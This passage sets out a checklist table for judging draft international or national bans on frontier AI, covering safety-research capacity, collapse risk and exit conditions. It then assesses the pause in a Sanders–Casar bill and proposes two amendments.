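| Term | What to check in the draft | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the project's speed | Can safety researchers inspect and retrain the strongest existing models? | They need a new law or a unanimous vote for each new method |
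| *s* | Does the project have staff, compute and several years of guaranteed money? | The text praises safety research but assigns nobody to do it |
| *h*, the risk of collapse | Who can end the ban, and how quickly? | One new leader can cancel it with a signature |
| *h* | Can inspectors find a covert project before it succeeds? | Inspections start a year after the ban does |
| *C*, the outlook after a collapse | How many chips and unused algorithms would exist on the day the ban failed? | The ban limits training runs but nothing else |
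| *C* | Who would be ahead if the race resumed, and would they have the project's safety methods? | Careful developers have closed while others kept working in secret |
| *E*, the outlook after a proper exit | What evidence ends the ban, and can reviewers see enough to judge it? | A date or an administrative task ends it |
| *E* | Who would control the most capable AI afterwards? | One government or company would, with no outside check |
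| *N*, the outlook with no ban | Could governments still pass a better ban later? | Supporters compare the draft only with an uncontrolled race |
| Cost of delay | Can people keep using existing AI, including in medicine? | The ban stops useful systems that pose little danger |
| Risk before the start | How long would companies have between the announcement and the first limits? | They have a year to train anything they like |

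On what should end a ban, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys existing treaties and lists possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI.

The pause on advanced AI in the Sanders–Casar bill would do fairly well on *h*, since a statute is harder to cancel than an executive order, but badly on *s* and *E*. Two amendments would help a great deal. One would exempt supervised safety research from the bill's fine-tuning limits, and the other would require the agency to review evidence about alignment before the pause can end.
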